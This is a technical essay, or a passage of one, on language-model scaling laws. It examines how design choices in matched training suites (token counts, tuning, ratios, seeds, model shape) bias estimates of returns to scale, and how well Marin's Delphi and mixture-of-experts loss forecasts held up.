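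The essay considers the case in which the two effects cancel exactly, but its argument doesn't require this. If the factor were 1.4, the number of tasks would grow only with roughly the square root of the parameter count, so 100 times the parameters would bring about 10 times the tasks. The essay also considers a less encouraging possibility, that human differences in ability are tiny and only look large to us. In that case, the small gaps in loss between models might also be small gaps in ability.

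Another reply is economic, and Ord largely accepts it. A system that could do more than half of all human work would be worth an enormous training bill, and income may rise faster than any technical measure of quality. Early believers in scaling had also noticed that training runs could grow thousands of times larger and a big company could still afford them. Ord concludes that the scaling laws demonstrate "poor but predictable scaling", and leaves open whether poor scaling is still worth paying for.

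### The suites are too far from the frontier

The largest Delphi run used about a thousandth of frontier compute, and the 255 models of Held and colleagues each used a millionth or less. Most people who study the leading laboratories' models say that progress there does not come mainly from scaling up a fixed recipe. They seldom discuss matched suites, but if they are right, the gap in compute matters more, and the suites measure only one ingredient of frontier progress, perhaps a minor one.

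Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) describes a nearly controlled comparison between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's score of 137 suggests that better pretraining also helps, though less than whatever separates GPT-4o from o3.

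With more models, the two contributions look closer to equal. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture.

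By this estimate, about half of the progress happened without any fall in loss. Scale could account for well under the remaining half, since better data and algorithms also reduce loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed frontier models.

Supporters of pretraining reply that later training works only because of what pretraining put into the model. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Raschka likewise says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training gives it access to that knowledge. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. If they are right, reinforcement learning may bring larger gains when it starts from a better-pretrained model. A comparison such as GPT-4o with o3 cannot test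 this, because both models start from about the same loss.

### Where the readings conflict

The three readings overlap a good deal. Ord calls the scaling laws "impressively smooth and long-lasting", and Raschka credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress. A person could consistently believe that ten times the compute would still remove 30% of a frontier model's reducible loss, that this is poor value on its own, and that laboratories have lately found cheaper ways to improve. The readings come into conflict over four questions:

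- Do the suites isolate the effect of scale? Batch size, learning rate and sometimes data change along with model size. If a recipe suits large models better than small ones, the curve will exaggerate returns to scale, and if it suits small models better, the curve will understate them.
- Do the fitted curves hold for much larger runs? Marin's forecast succeeded, but *Meta Models* (2026) fitted the Hoffmann formula to Delphi's smaller runs and missed the larger ones by about eight times as much on average. A smooth set of runs does not guarantee a good forecast, since the choice of formula matters too.
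- Does lower loss bring matching gains on tasks? Ord's pessimism depends on how much ability each further nat buys. Forecasting this is hard: *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested Marin's method of predicting task accuracy from predicted loss, and found that even small errors in the loss could throw the accuracy far off.
- How much does the distance from the frontier matter? If reinforcement learning amplifies what pretraining provides, returns to pretraining remain central however the laboratories divide their budgets. If it can substitute for better pretraining, the suites reveal much less about future progress. Researchers could begin to test this by giving every model in a matched suite the same reinforcement learning and checking whether the larger ones gain more.

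## Does a suite isolate the effect of scale?

Even a suite whose models share every setting can give a wrong estimate of returns to scale. Its makers must decide how many tokens each model gets, how carefully to tune each size, how many times to repeat a run and what shape the models take. Any of these choices can change the slope of the curve of loss against compute, and they don't all change it in the same direction.

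### Holding the number of tokens fixed

Every Pythia model trains on about 300 billion tokens. The Hoffmann formula gives a rough estimate of how this fixed token count affects the curve. In the table, the first five rows hold tokens at 300 billion and vary only model size, and the last row raises both.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss (nats) |
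|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 300 billion | 4,300 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.82 |
| 1 billion | 300 billion | 300 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 2.30 |
| 12 billion | 300 billion | 25 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 2.09 |
| 120 billion | 300 billion | 2.5 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2.01 |
| 1.2 trillion | 300 billion | 0.25 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.97 |
| 120 billion | 3 trillion | 25 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.89 |

With D fixed, the data penalty B/D^β stays at 0.25 nats. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.69 gives a floor of 1.94 nats for any model trained on 300 billion tokens, however large. The design of such a suite therefore makes loss level off as models grow. The last two rows use equal compute, and the shortage of text raises the larger model's loss by 0.08 nats.

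At the small end, the same design overstates the returns to scale. A model with 70 million parameters can't make much use of 300 billion tokens. By the formula, the same compute would have trained a model with about 720 million parameters on 29 billion tokens, to a loss of 2.57 instead of 2.82. As compute rises from that of the smallest Pythia model to that of the largest, loss falls by 0.72 nats along the fixed-token path but by 0.48 along the compute-optimal one. The two paths are equally steep at about 5 billion parameters, so a suite like Pythia overstates the returns to scale under compute-optimal training below that size and understates them above it.

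These figures are only an illustration, since Pythia has its own recipe and the constants are imprecise. *Chinchilla Scaling* found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding the published constants noticeably biases the formula's predictions. But small Pythia models do appear to get worse during their long training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the runs for five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on test questions dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest.

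The simplest remedy is to vary the number of training tokens as well, as Cerebras-GPT and the IsoFLOP suites do. Another, which takes less compute, is to treat the checkpoints of each run as models trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues warned against this because mid-run checkpoints come before the learning rate has fallen. They found that performance clearly suffered when the learning-rate schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. Choshen and colleagues, however, found that fits with checkpoints usually predict better than fits to the end of training alone, provided they exclude checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens. For some families, including Pythia, excluding these cut the error in predicting the largest model from over 15% to between 4 and 10%.

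### The disagreement over how to split compute

A mistake of this kind once influenced the whole field. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2.

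With a thousand times the compute, a model would be about 170 times larger and train on 6 times the text under the Kaplan rule, compared with about 32 times for each under the Hoffmann rule. Developers had largely followed Kaplan, making models larger while keeping the number of training tokens roughly fixed. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all three trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. By the Hoffmann formula, a well-balanced run could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute.

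Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the two rules directly. At 10^21 FLOP, the optimal model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under the Kaplan rule and about 2.9 billion under theirs. They trained a model close to each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one did better.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributed the gap between its scaling law and Kaplan's to the learning-rate schedule. The Kaplan runs all used a schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs ended before the learning rate had come down, which made training on less text look worse than it was. The explanation was reasonable, but the schedule accounted for little of the gap.

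In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Kaplan result and then changed one part of the procedure at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two collections of web text. At each stage they estimated the exponent *a* in N ∝ C^a, where N is the best model size for a compute budget C. An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

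| Procedure | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the Kaplan set-up | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first correction is to count the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token. Kaplan and colleagues left it out. This omits about 10% of the compute in the largest models here but about 90% in the smallest, so the small runs appeared to use far less compute than they did.

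The second concerns warm-up, the opening stretch of a run in which the learning rate climbs to its peak. The Kaplan warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size. For small models, that was close to or more than all the text they should have trained on, so they had to train longer just to finish warm-up. Small models therefore seemed to need a lot of text, and the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with model size. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

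The last step adjusts the batch size, the learning rate and a setting that controls how much the optimizer smooths its estimates from batch to batch. In the Kaplan set-up, every batch held about half a million tokens, which left small compute-optimal models with only a few hundred training steps. With settings suited to each model size, the exponent came within 1% of 0.5 on RefinedWeb. The final experiment used a constant learning rate, so learning-rate decay can't be essential to the Hoffmann result.

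### Equal settings and equal tuning

The Kaplan runs all used the same warm-up and batch size, and this was part of the problem. A suite can use the same settings at every size without those settings being equally good at every size. A designer who wants to study how training changes a model may prefer identical settings. For measuring returns to scale, equally good settings matter more, because a badly tuned model has a higher loss than a well-tuned model of the same size trained on the same data.

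Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered loss by up to 0.5 nats at low compute, but did little at the largest scales they tested. Learning-rate decay, by contrast, helped more as compute grew.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how sensitivity to tuning changes with size. They trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best final loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This threshold is generous, since 0.1 bits per character is nearly 0.3 nats per token at an average of four characters per token. Even so, someone who tries four random settings has a 28% chance of meeting it with the 4-million-parameter model and a 73% chance with the 134-million-parameter model. Reaching 73%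 with the smaller model takes 16 tries.

Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions matter when tuning, and found that this number fell toward one as models grew. A larger model is therefore easier to tune, both because good settings take up more of the space and because fewer combinations of settings make a difference.

A suite that gives every size the same modest tuning effort will tend to leave its small models further from their best achievable loss than its large ones. This makes the loss curve steeper and exaggerates returns to scale. For example, the Hoffmann formula predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute, from 2.2 × 10^20 to 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, lowers loss by 0.41 nats. If poor tuning adds 0.1 nats to the smaller run only, the measured fall is 0.51 nats. A forecast based on that figure would be too optimistic, and a normal larger run would look like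 a sign that scaling was starting to stall.

A suite can also understate returns to scale. Never lowering the learning rate does this because it hurts the performance of large models more than small ones. So does tuning the small models thoroughly and copying a poor setting to the large ones.

A smooth curve also does not prove that the tuning was right. Porian and colleagues found that their untuned curve of loss against compute nearly matched the fully corrected one, because two errors cancelled out: the small runs had high losses, and their compute was undercounted. The recommended model size was still badly wrong before the corrections.

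Lourie and colleagues found that tuning mattered more than any other part of the procedure. They fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on larger ones. With 4 or 16 settings tried at each size, no usable scaling law appeared. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. The method of counting parameters, which strongly affected Porian and colleagues' results, made little difference here. The two results are compatible because Porian and colleagues studied the best split of a budget, whereas Lourie and colleagues judged how well a formula predicts loss. Learning-rate decay also affected these quantities differently, hardly changing the best split but cutting the squared error of the loss predictions by 98%.

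Designers now have several ways to keep the tuning equal. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters, fitted a power law to each, and used the fits to set the values for larger models. The search took 2 × 10^20 FLOP, slightly more than one of their scaling experiments. They concluded that less than a tenth of that would have been enough. Dey and colleagues used maximal update parameterization for the same purpose in part of Cerebras-GPT, and Marin's Delphi derives its settings from a formula.

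Lourie and colleagues recommend doing most of the searching at sizes where runs take little compute. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or about 65,000 runs with 4 million. They also work out how to divide the runs between sizes. With M random trials at a size where γ directions matter, the expected distance from the best loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Halving it takes four times as many trials if γ is 4, but only 1.4 times as many if γ is 1. Errors at the ends of the size range tilt the curve most, so those sizes need the most care relative to the compute a run takes. Nobody has yet tried the full scheme, which Lourie and colleagues leave to later work.

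### Training every model at one ratio

Giving every model 20 tokens per parameter avoids the fixed-token problem, but parameters and tokens then increase together, so we cannot tell from the losses which of them caused the improvement.

The algebra is short. If D = kN, the data penalty becomes B/(kN)^β, which is also a power of N. When α and β are equal, the formula collapses to

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α.

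The runs determine only the sum in the numerator. Any A and B that give the same sum fit equally well.

Suppose two fits both have exponents of 0.31 for model size and data. For a model with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, one fit attributes 0.15 nats of reducible loss to model size and 0.25 to data, and the other reverses these amounts. Both predict a loss of 2.09 nats for this model and 1.89 for one with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Their predictions differ when a developer has run out of text and can only add parameters. With ten times the parameters, the first fit predicts a loss of 2.01 and the second 1.96, so the extra parameters reduce loss by more than 1.5 times as much under the second fit.

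In practice the exponents are close but not equal. The Hoffmann values differ by 0.06, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that an exponent of one third for both fits the Chinchilla data well. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved that the uncertainty becomes very large as the gap between the exponents closes. Using the Hoffmann exponents and their own model sizes, they found that the confidence interval for A was about 10,000 times as wide as the one for the combined coefficient.

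Kricheli and colleagues then trained models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. One design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other was a grid that crossed ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text, so the ratio varied much more. They fitted four scaling formulas to each design and tested the predictions on the same held-out models. The formulas fitted to the grid predicted better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons and had a typical error of 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the narrow design, even though the formulas fitted to the narrow design matched their own training runs more closely.

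The losing design had 12 ratios, so that win rate shows the harm of a narrow range, while the proof covers only a single ratio. The 1,500 comparisons reuse the same training runs and differ partly in the random starting points of the fitting procedure, so they are far from 1,500 independent tests. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from ten public releases, which include much larger models, the broader subsets won only about half the time. The mathematical problem does not depend on model size, but its practical importance at a billion parameters and above is still unclear.

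The choice of runs can greatly change the recommended model size. On Wikipedia text, the narrow design implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while the grid implied C^0.68. These exponents differ by more than those in the published Kaplan and Hoffmann rules, even though only the choice of runs changed. The grid's fit was also imperfect, since it estimated the irreducible loss as zero.

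A single-ratio suite such as Cerebras-GPT can still show how loss falls when a developer increases parameters and tokens together, since that needs only the combined coefficient. But it can't show how much of the gain would remain if text were scarce. The data penalty is the same for all of Pythia's finished models, so a fit to them can't separate it from the irreducible loss.

The remedy is to spread the ratios. Kricheli and colleagues offer a test that designers can run before training any models. They applied it to 24 published designs, and 11 passed, including that of Hoffmann and colleagues, whose ratios run from 0.04 to 341. The 13 that failed included DataDecide, which has a single ratio of 100, and the Allen Institute's ladder, which has ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200. Twenty runs divided evenly between ratios of 20 and 400 would pass. When a design fails, the split between size and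 data is poorly determined, but the fit may still be good enough for other purposes.

### Random variation between runs

Most suites train each size once. A model's performance depends partly on a random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training text, so an unusually good seed for a small model or a bad one for a large model can look like a change in returns to scale.

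Choshen and colleagues estimate the variation at up to 4% of the loss. For a loss of 2.09 nats, that is 0.08 nats, or two thirds of the gain the Hoffmann formula predicts from the next tenfold increase in compute. If two runs each had an error of that size, the uncertainty in the difference between them would be about 0.12 nats, as large as the expected gain.

This is probably too pessimistic for current models. The figure is an upper limit, and Choshen and colleagues support it by citing a 2021 study that reached 3.5% with BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reports an uncertainty of about 0.4% in one set of small runs and 0.8% in another. Those models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the comparison is not exact, but 0.8% would be less than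 0.02 nats.

PolyPythias gives the most direct evidence for a matched suite. It adds nine runs to the original one at each of five sizes, for 50 in all. Van der Wal and colleagues found that larger models consistently beat smaller ones on tasks that any of them could do, and that runs of the same size developed in much the same way. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) likewise found that the probabilities these models give to words hardly depend on the seed after the first few steps. Individual answers are less stable. Two runs of the same size scored only about 0.5 for agreement on answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

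Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusually poor accuracy. A suite with one run per size would have had a one in five chance of getting a bad run at that size. Failures like these only raise the loss, so if they are more common in large models, they will make returns to scale look worse than they are. The five sizes tested are all small, and ten runs at the largest are too few to show whether failures become more common with scale.

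One odd model can also spoil an otherwise good curve. Choshen and colleagues found that including Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model sometimes made forecasts worse, and that leaving out each model in turn did not identify the one responsible. They also report that two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, released before and after a code correction, differ in loss by 40%. This is ten times their figure for random variation, so an undocumented error in the recipe can affect loss much more than the random seed does.

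Repeating every run would help average out the randomness, but it takes a lot of compute. Choshen and colleagues advise using that compute to train more sizes instead, since adding sizes also averages out some of the randomness and provides information about scale. They consider five models a safe minimum.

### Width and depth

Returns to scale will look too high if the larger models in a suite are closer to the best shape than the smaller ones, and too low if the smaller ones are closer.

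McLeish and colleagues deliberately varied model shape in Gemstones and found that deeper models reach a lower loss and make fewer errors on benchmarks for the same number of FLOP. But deeper models take much longer to train with common open-source software, which runs them less efficiently. A developer who pays for chip time might therefore choose a wider model than a curve against FLOP would suggest.

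*The Depth Delusion* (2026), however, argues that adding layers beyond a critical depth makes a model worse. It estimates that this depth grows only as the 0.44 power of width, so doubling the width allows about 36% more layers. If so, a suite that adds layers faster than this will eventually make its largest models too deep. *Neural Scaling Universality* derives a best ratio of width to depth from separate scaling laws for each, and reports that the shapes of the models behind the Farseer formula agree with it. Shape should cause little distortion in families designed this carefully.

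Gemstones also shows how far an estimate can move when only the selection of models changes. Like Porian and colleagues, McLeish and colleagues estimated the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute. Tracing the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, they got 0.46 with all checkpoints and 0.80 with only those after 120 billion tokens. Checkpoints up to 100 billion tokens gave 0.50. Runs of that length with half the learning rate gave 0.51, and checkpoints of similar length with the learning rate lowered to zero gave 0.60.

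Fitting the Hoffmann formula instead gave steadier exponents, from 0.67 to 0.75 across the same changes. These values are further from the 0.5 that others found, so the steadier fit is not necessarily more accurate. McLeish and colleagues then kept only five models that resembled ones in the Hoffmann data, at similar token counts. This lowered the exponent for Gemstones by 0.06 and raised the exponent for the Hoffmann data by 0.10.

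All these exponents describe how to divide a compute budget between parameters and text. They do not directly measure how fast loss falls, and they make the suites look less reliable as evidence on returns than they are. Near the best split, shifting some compute from parameters to text changes loss very little, so the best split is hard to estimate precisely, and a modest error in it raises loss only slightly.

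McLeish and colleagues reduce the effect of poorly shaped models by drawing the tightest convex boundary beneath all the points on the loss curves and fitting only to the models that touch it. They also adjust the learning rate for width and depth, so that models with unusual shapes are not also badly tuned.

Even with all these precautions, a suite measures returns to scale only for its own architecture. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) compared a standard transformer with versions that gain layers during training. They worked out settings separately for each architecture, because the wrong settings would have distorted its scaling curve. To reach the same loss as the best growing model, the standard model needed 1.55 times as much compute at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

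An advantage that widens with scale means a steeper curve, but Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures only shift the curve. The measurements stop well below the scale of the largest open suites, so the advantage could still disappear at larger scales. If it persists, poor returns in a suite of standard transformers would be partly due to their architecture, and a laboratory could improve its returns to scale by changing the architecture.

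## Do the fitted curves hold for much larger runs?

A fitted curve describes returns to scale only over the range of models it was fitted to. Laboratories use most of their training compute on runs far beyond that range. To find out whether a curve holds there, researchers have to forecast the loss of a much larger model and then train that model.

Marin's Delphi suite, released in May 2026, is the best-documented test of this kind because the team registered its forecast in advance. The predicted run used about 330 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

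### How Marin made the Delphi forecast

Before comparing sizes, Marin needed a way to train every size equally well. *Meta Models* describes a sweep of 3,737 runs in which the team varied seven optimizer settings at 24 combinations of model width, batch size and token count. Each combination got about 156 trials, which is thorough by the standard of Lourie and colleagues' experiments.

Each run's settings are derived from its compute budget by a rule that lowers the learning rate for longer runs. The rule multiplies the rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. Before adjustments for model size and batch size, a run on 7 billion tokens uses 74% of the reference rate, and the largest run, on 628 billion, uses 19%.

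Two other choices remove sources of error that had distorted the results of earlier suites. The optimizer, AdamH, keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant, so the team doesn't need weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training and requires separate tuning. The learning rate rises over the first 10% of every run and falls to zero over the last 20%. Because these stages are fractions of the run, even short runs complete the schedule, which the small Kaplan runs did not.

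The team fitted its law to 81 runs with budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. At each budget it trained models of several sizes, including some far from the best size for that budget. The Marin Community describes one such run, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on only 7 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model about a quarter of that size.

The fitted curves were tested on seven larger runs: three at 10^21 FLOP with different random seeds, three at 10^22, and one at 10^23. In the 10^23 run, Marin trained the 25-billion-parameter model in batches of about 8.4 million tokens. Its final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

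The factor of 330 makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it compares the big run with only the largest of the small runs. All 81 small runs together used more compute than the largest one alone, though less than a quarter of what the big run needed. That total excludes the tuning sweep, which used additional compute.

Marin also forecast scores on MMLU, the programming problems of HumanEval and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. It first predicted a soft metric, such as the probability the model would assign to the right answer, and then converted that prediction into a score using a curve fitted to an outside pool of models. The conversion therefore depends on models that do not share Delphi's recipe.

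### How much one close result proves

Marin trained only one model at 10^23 FLOP, so nobody knows how much its loss would change with another seed. The estimates of random variation from small mixture-of-experts runs were 0.4% and 0.8%. If Delphi's largest models vary as much, even a perfect law would usually miss by more than 0.2% (about 0.005 nats for a loss between 2 and 3 nats), and part of the agreement was luck.

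The other six test runs also support summarizing the method's accuracy as about 1% rather than 0.2%. *Meta Models* reports that Marin's forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average across all seven runs. If that figure and the 0.2% refer to the same measure of loss, the forecast missed the six smaller runs by about 0.020 nats on average. That is four times its error on the largest run, although the six were much closer to the fitted range.

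An error of 0.02 nats is still small compared with the effect of scale. By the Hoffmann formula, a tenfold increase in compute from 10^23 FLOP should lower loss by about 0.1 nats. A forecast this accurate would show if a run's loss had fallen by only half that much.

*Meta Models* gave several other methods the same 81 small runs, and their predictions for the seven larger runs were much worse.

| Method | Average miss (nats) |
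|---|---|
| TabPFN, correcting the Hoffmann formula | 0.009 |
| Marin's own forecast | 0.018 |
| TabPFN without the formula | 0.053 |
| XGBoost | 0.128 |
| Hoffmann formula alone | 0.149 |
| NCPL | 0.204 |

TabPFN is a general-purpose model that fills in missing values in tables of numbers, and XGBoost combines many decision trees. NCPL is a language model fine-tuned to predict the results of training runs.

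The plain Hoffmann formula's forecast error was larger than the improvement from a tenfold increase in compute. Anyone relying on it alone could have mistaken an ordinary run for a break in the scaling law. A shortfall against a forecast is evidence of a break only if it is clearly larger than the forecasting method's usual error.

TabPFN's lead over Marin does not hold at 10^23 FLOP, where TabPFN missed by 0.032 nats, several times Marin's error. It missed the runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP by only 0.005 and 0.006 nats. Six of the seven test runs lie within a factor of about 33 of the fitted range, so the average mostly reflects accuracy on short forecasts. *Meta Models* also did this analysis after the results were public, whereas Marin had committed to its forecasts beforehand.

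TabPFN was also more accurate on the small runs than on the largest. When *Meta Models* left out all the runs at one budget and predicted them from the rest of the 81, the average error was 0.0044 nats. The error at 10^23 was seven times as large. Predicting a point between known points is much easier than predicting one far beyond them, so a good score on the first is weak evidence of accuracy on the second.

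### Why smooth data allow different forecasts

For runs that divide their compute in the best way, the Hoffmann formula reduces to

L = E + K/C^γ,

where K and γ are constants. The curve's steepness, measured as the fall in loss for each unit of ln C, is γ(L − E).

A set of runs determines the loss and steepness of a fitted curve fairly well. But a second curve with a higher floor E can match both if it also has a larger γ, which makes it fall faster toward that floor. Within the fitted range, the two curves differ only slightly in curvature, and small errors in the losses can hide the difference.

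The table illustrates this with three curves that all pass through 3.27 nats at 3 × 10^18 FLOP and 2.47 nats at 3 × 10^20 FLOP. These two compute budgets are the ends of Delphi's fitted range, but the losses in the table are not Delphi's own. The middle row is the Hoffmann formula.

| Irreducible loss E | Exponent γ | Loss at 3 × 10^19 | Loss at 10^23 | Loss at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.131 | 2.81 | 1.95 | 1.68 |
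| 1.69 | 0.154 | 2.80 | 2.01 | 1.80 |
| 1.90 | 0.191 | 2.78 | 2.09 | 1.95 |

The curves differ most in the middle of the range, where they are less than 0.03 nats apart. A modest tuning error or an unlucky seed could make any of them look best. They differ by about 0.13 nats at 10^23 FLOP and 0.27 at 10^26. All three curves are smooth, and a chart of the small runs would not show that they diverge at larger scales.

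Longer runs help more than extra runs at the same budgets, which only average out noise, because longer runs extend the curve to where the candidate fits predict different results.

The forecast also depends on which runs are fitted. Forecasting a compute-optimal run requires only the path of lowest loss across compute budgets. Fitting the whole surface L(N, D) means also matching badly balanced runs, such as the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on one token per parameter. If the formula describes those runs poorly, including them will shift the fit and may make it wrong about the lowest-loss path. This could explain some of the plain formula's failure on Delphi, though *Meta Models* did not test this.

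The formula is more accurate over shorter extrapolations. *Meta Models* found average errors of 0.021 and 0.026 nats on two other collections of training runs, for models larger than any in the fit. For Delphi, correcting the formula's predictions worked better than ignoring them (see the table of methods), so the formula had captured much of the pattern even where its own forecast was poor.

Two people can also fit the same formula to the same runs and get different constants, because the software may stop searching before it finds the best values. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the search from five constants to two, α and β, which a computer can cover almost exhaustively. For any given α and β, the Hoffmann formula is linear in the other three constants, so non-negative least squares, a standard method that keeps them from falling below zero,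 gives their best values.

### A second fit to Hoffmann's data

The best-known dispute over a fit concerns the Hoffmann constants themselves. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered many of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They obtained

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

The irreducible loss in the new fit is 0.13 nats higher than in the original fit, and the data penalty falls faster as text is added. For a model with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, close to the largest run in the original data, the two fits predict almost the same loss, 2.09 nats with the old constants and 2.10 with the new.

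If compute grows 1,000-fold, with parameters and tokens raised in equal proportion, the old constants predict a loss of 1.83 nats and the new ones 1.90. The predicted improvement is 0.26 nats under the old constants and 0.20 under the new ones, which is almost a quarter less. The remaining reducible loss would be 0.14 nats under the old constants and only 0.08 under the new ones.

A forecaster can predict the next run's loss nearly correctly even with a wrong value for E. Claims about how close the field is to the limit depend directly on E, so they are much less reliable.

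Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated that error ranges as narrow as those of the original fit would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when the original team had probably done fewer than 500. Even a range that reflects the noise can mislead, because it is normally calculated as if the formula were right, so it covers uncertainty about γ and E but not the possibility that the curve changes form beyond the data.

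### Forecasts for mixture-of-experts models

Marin later made forecasts for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Their training compute depends on the active parameters, which are the ones a token passes through.

The first model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and its training used about 10^23 FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launch and that the finished model achieved a lower loss. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1% (0.023 nats) of the forecast.

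The second, Snowball, had 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Snowball also finished within 1% of its target and that neither run had any loss spikes. Snowball trained on about 5,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with 25 for the largest Delphi model, so its result shows that forecasts can be accurate for heavily overtrained models too.

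These two results make it less likely that Delphi was a fluke. They involved a different architecture and, in Snowball's case, a different data mixture, though they are not fully independent of Delphi because the same team used related methods.

#### The 535-billion-parameter run

Marin's largest forecast is for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, trained on 18 trillion tokens. It predicts the model's loss on Paloma, a benchmark of text from many sources. By the 6ND rule, with active parameters for N, the training run takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 25 times as much as Delphi's largest run and a fortieth of frontier compute. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) states that the forecast is based on runs 300 times smaller.

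*Meta Models* followed this run as it happened. The Marin team forecast its loss with the law L = 1.5 + A/C^α, fitted to four smaller runs at each stage of training. Fixing the irreducible loss at 1.5 avoids estimating it from four points, but any error in that value biases the forecast.

Across 14 evaluations in the first 14.6% of training, Marin's law was off by an average of 0.058 nats. This is about 2.6% of the loss at that stage and roughly three times the law's average error on the Delphi test runs. Early losses depend heavily on the learning rate and on how far warm-up has progressed, so the error at the end of training may differ. Hall wrote in early September that the run was matching the team's predictions.

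The competing forecast in *Meta Models* missed by only 0.022 nats, but it also used five evaluations from the first 3.84% of the large run. With only the four smaller runs as input, TabPFN missed by 0.079 nats, more than Marin's law did. Most of the benefit therefore came from those early evaluations. Such a forecast is useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but it doesn't test whether small models alone can predict a large one.

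*Meta Models* also gave 90% intervals for its forecast, and all 14 later evaluations fell inside them. Successive points on one loss curve are closely related, so this is closer to one successful prediction than to 14. The interval for the end of training was also about 0.6 nats wide, from 1.85 to 2.46. That is more than twice the drop in loss that the Hoffmann formula predicts from a thousandfold increase in compute at the scale of the largest Pythia model, so almost any run that did not fail outright would land inside it.

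Training finished on November 5, 2026. Even if the final loss exactly matched its target, the run would be a weaker test of scaling than Delphi's because the recipe changed during training. Dial describes a mid-run update to the data mixture, a planned second phase with another mixture, and two increases in the length of text the model handles at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000.

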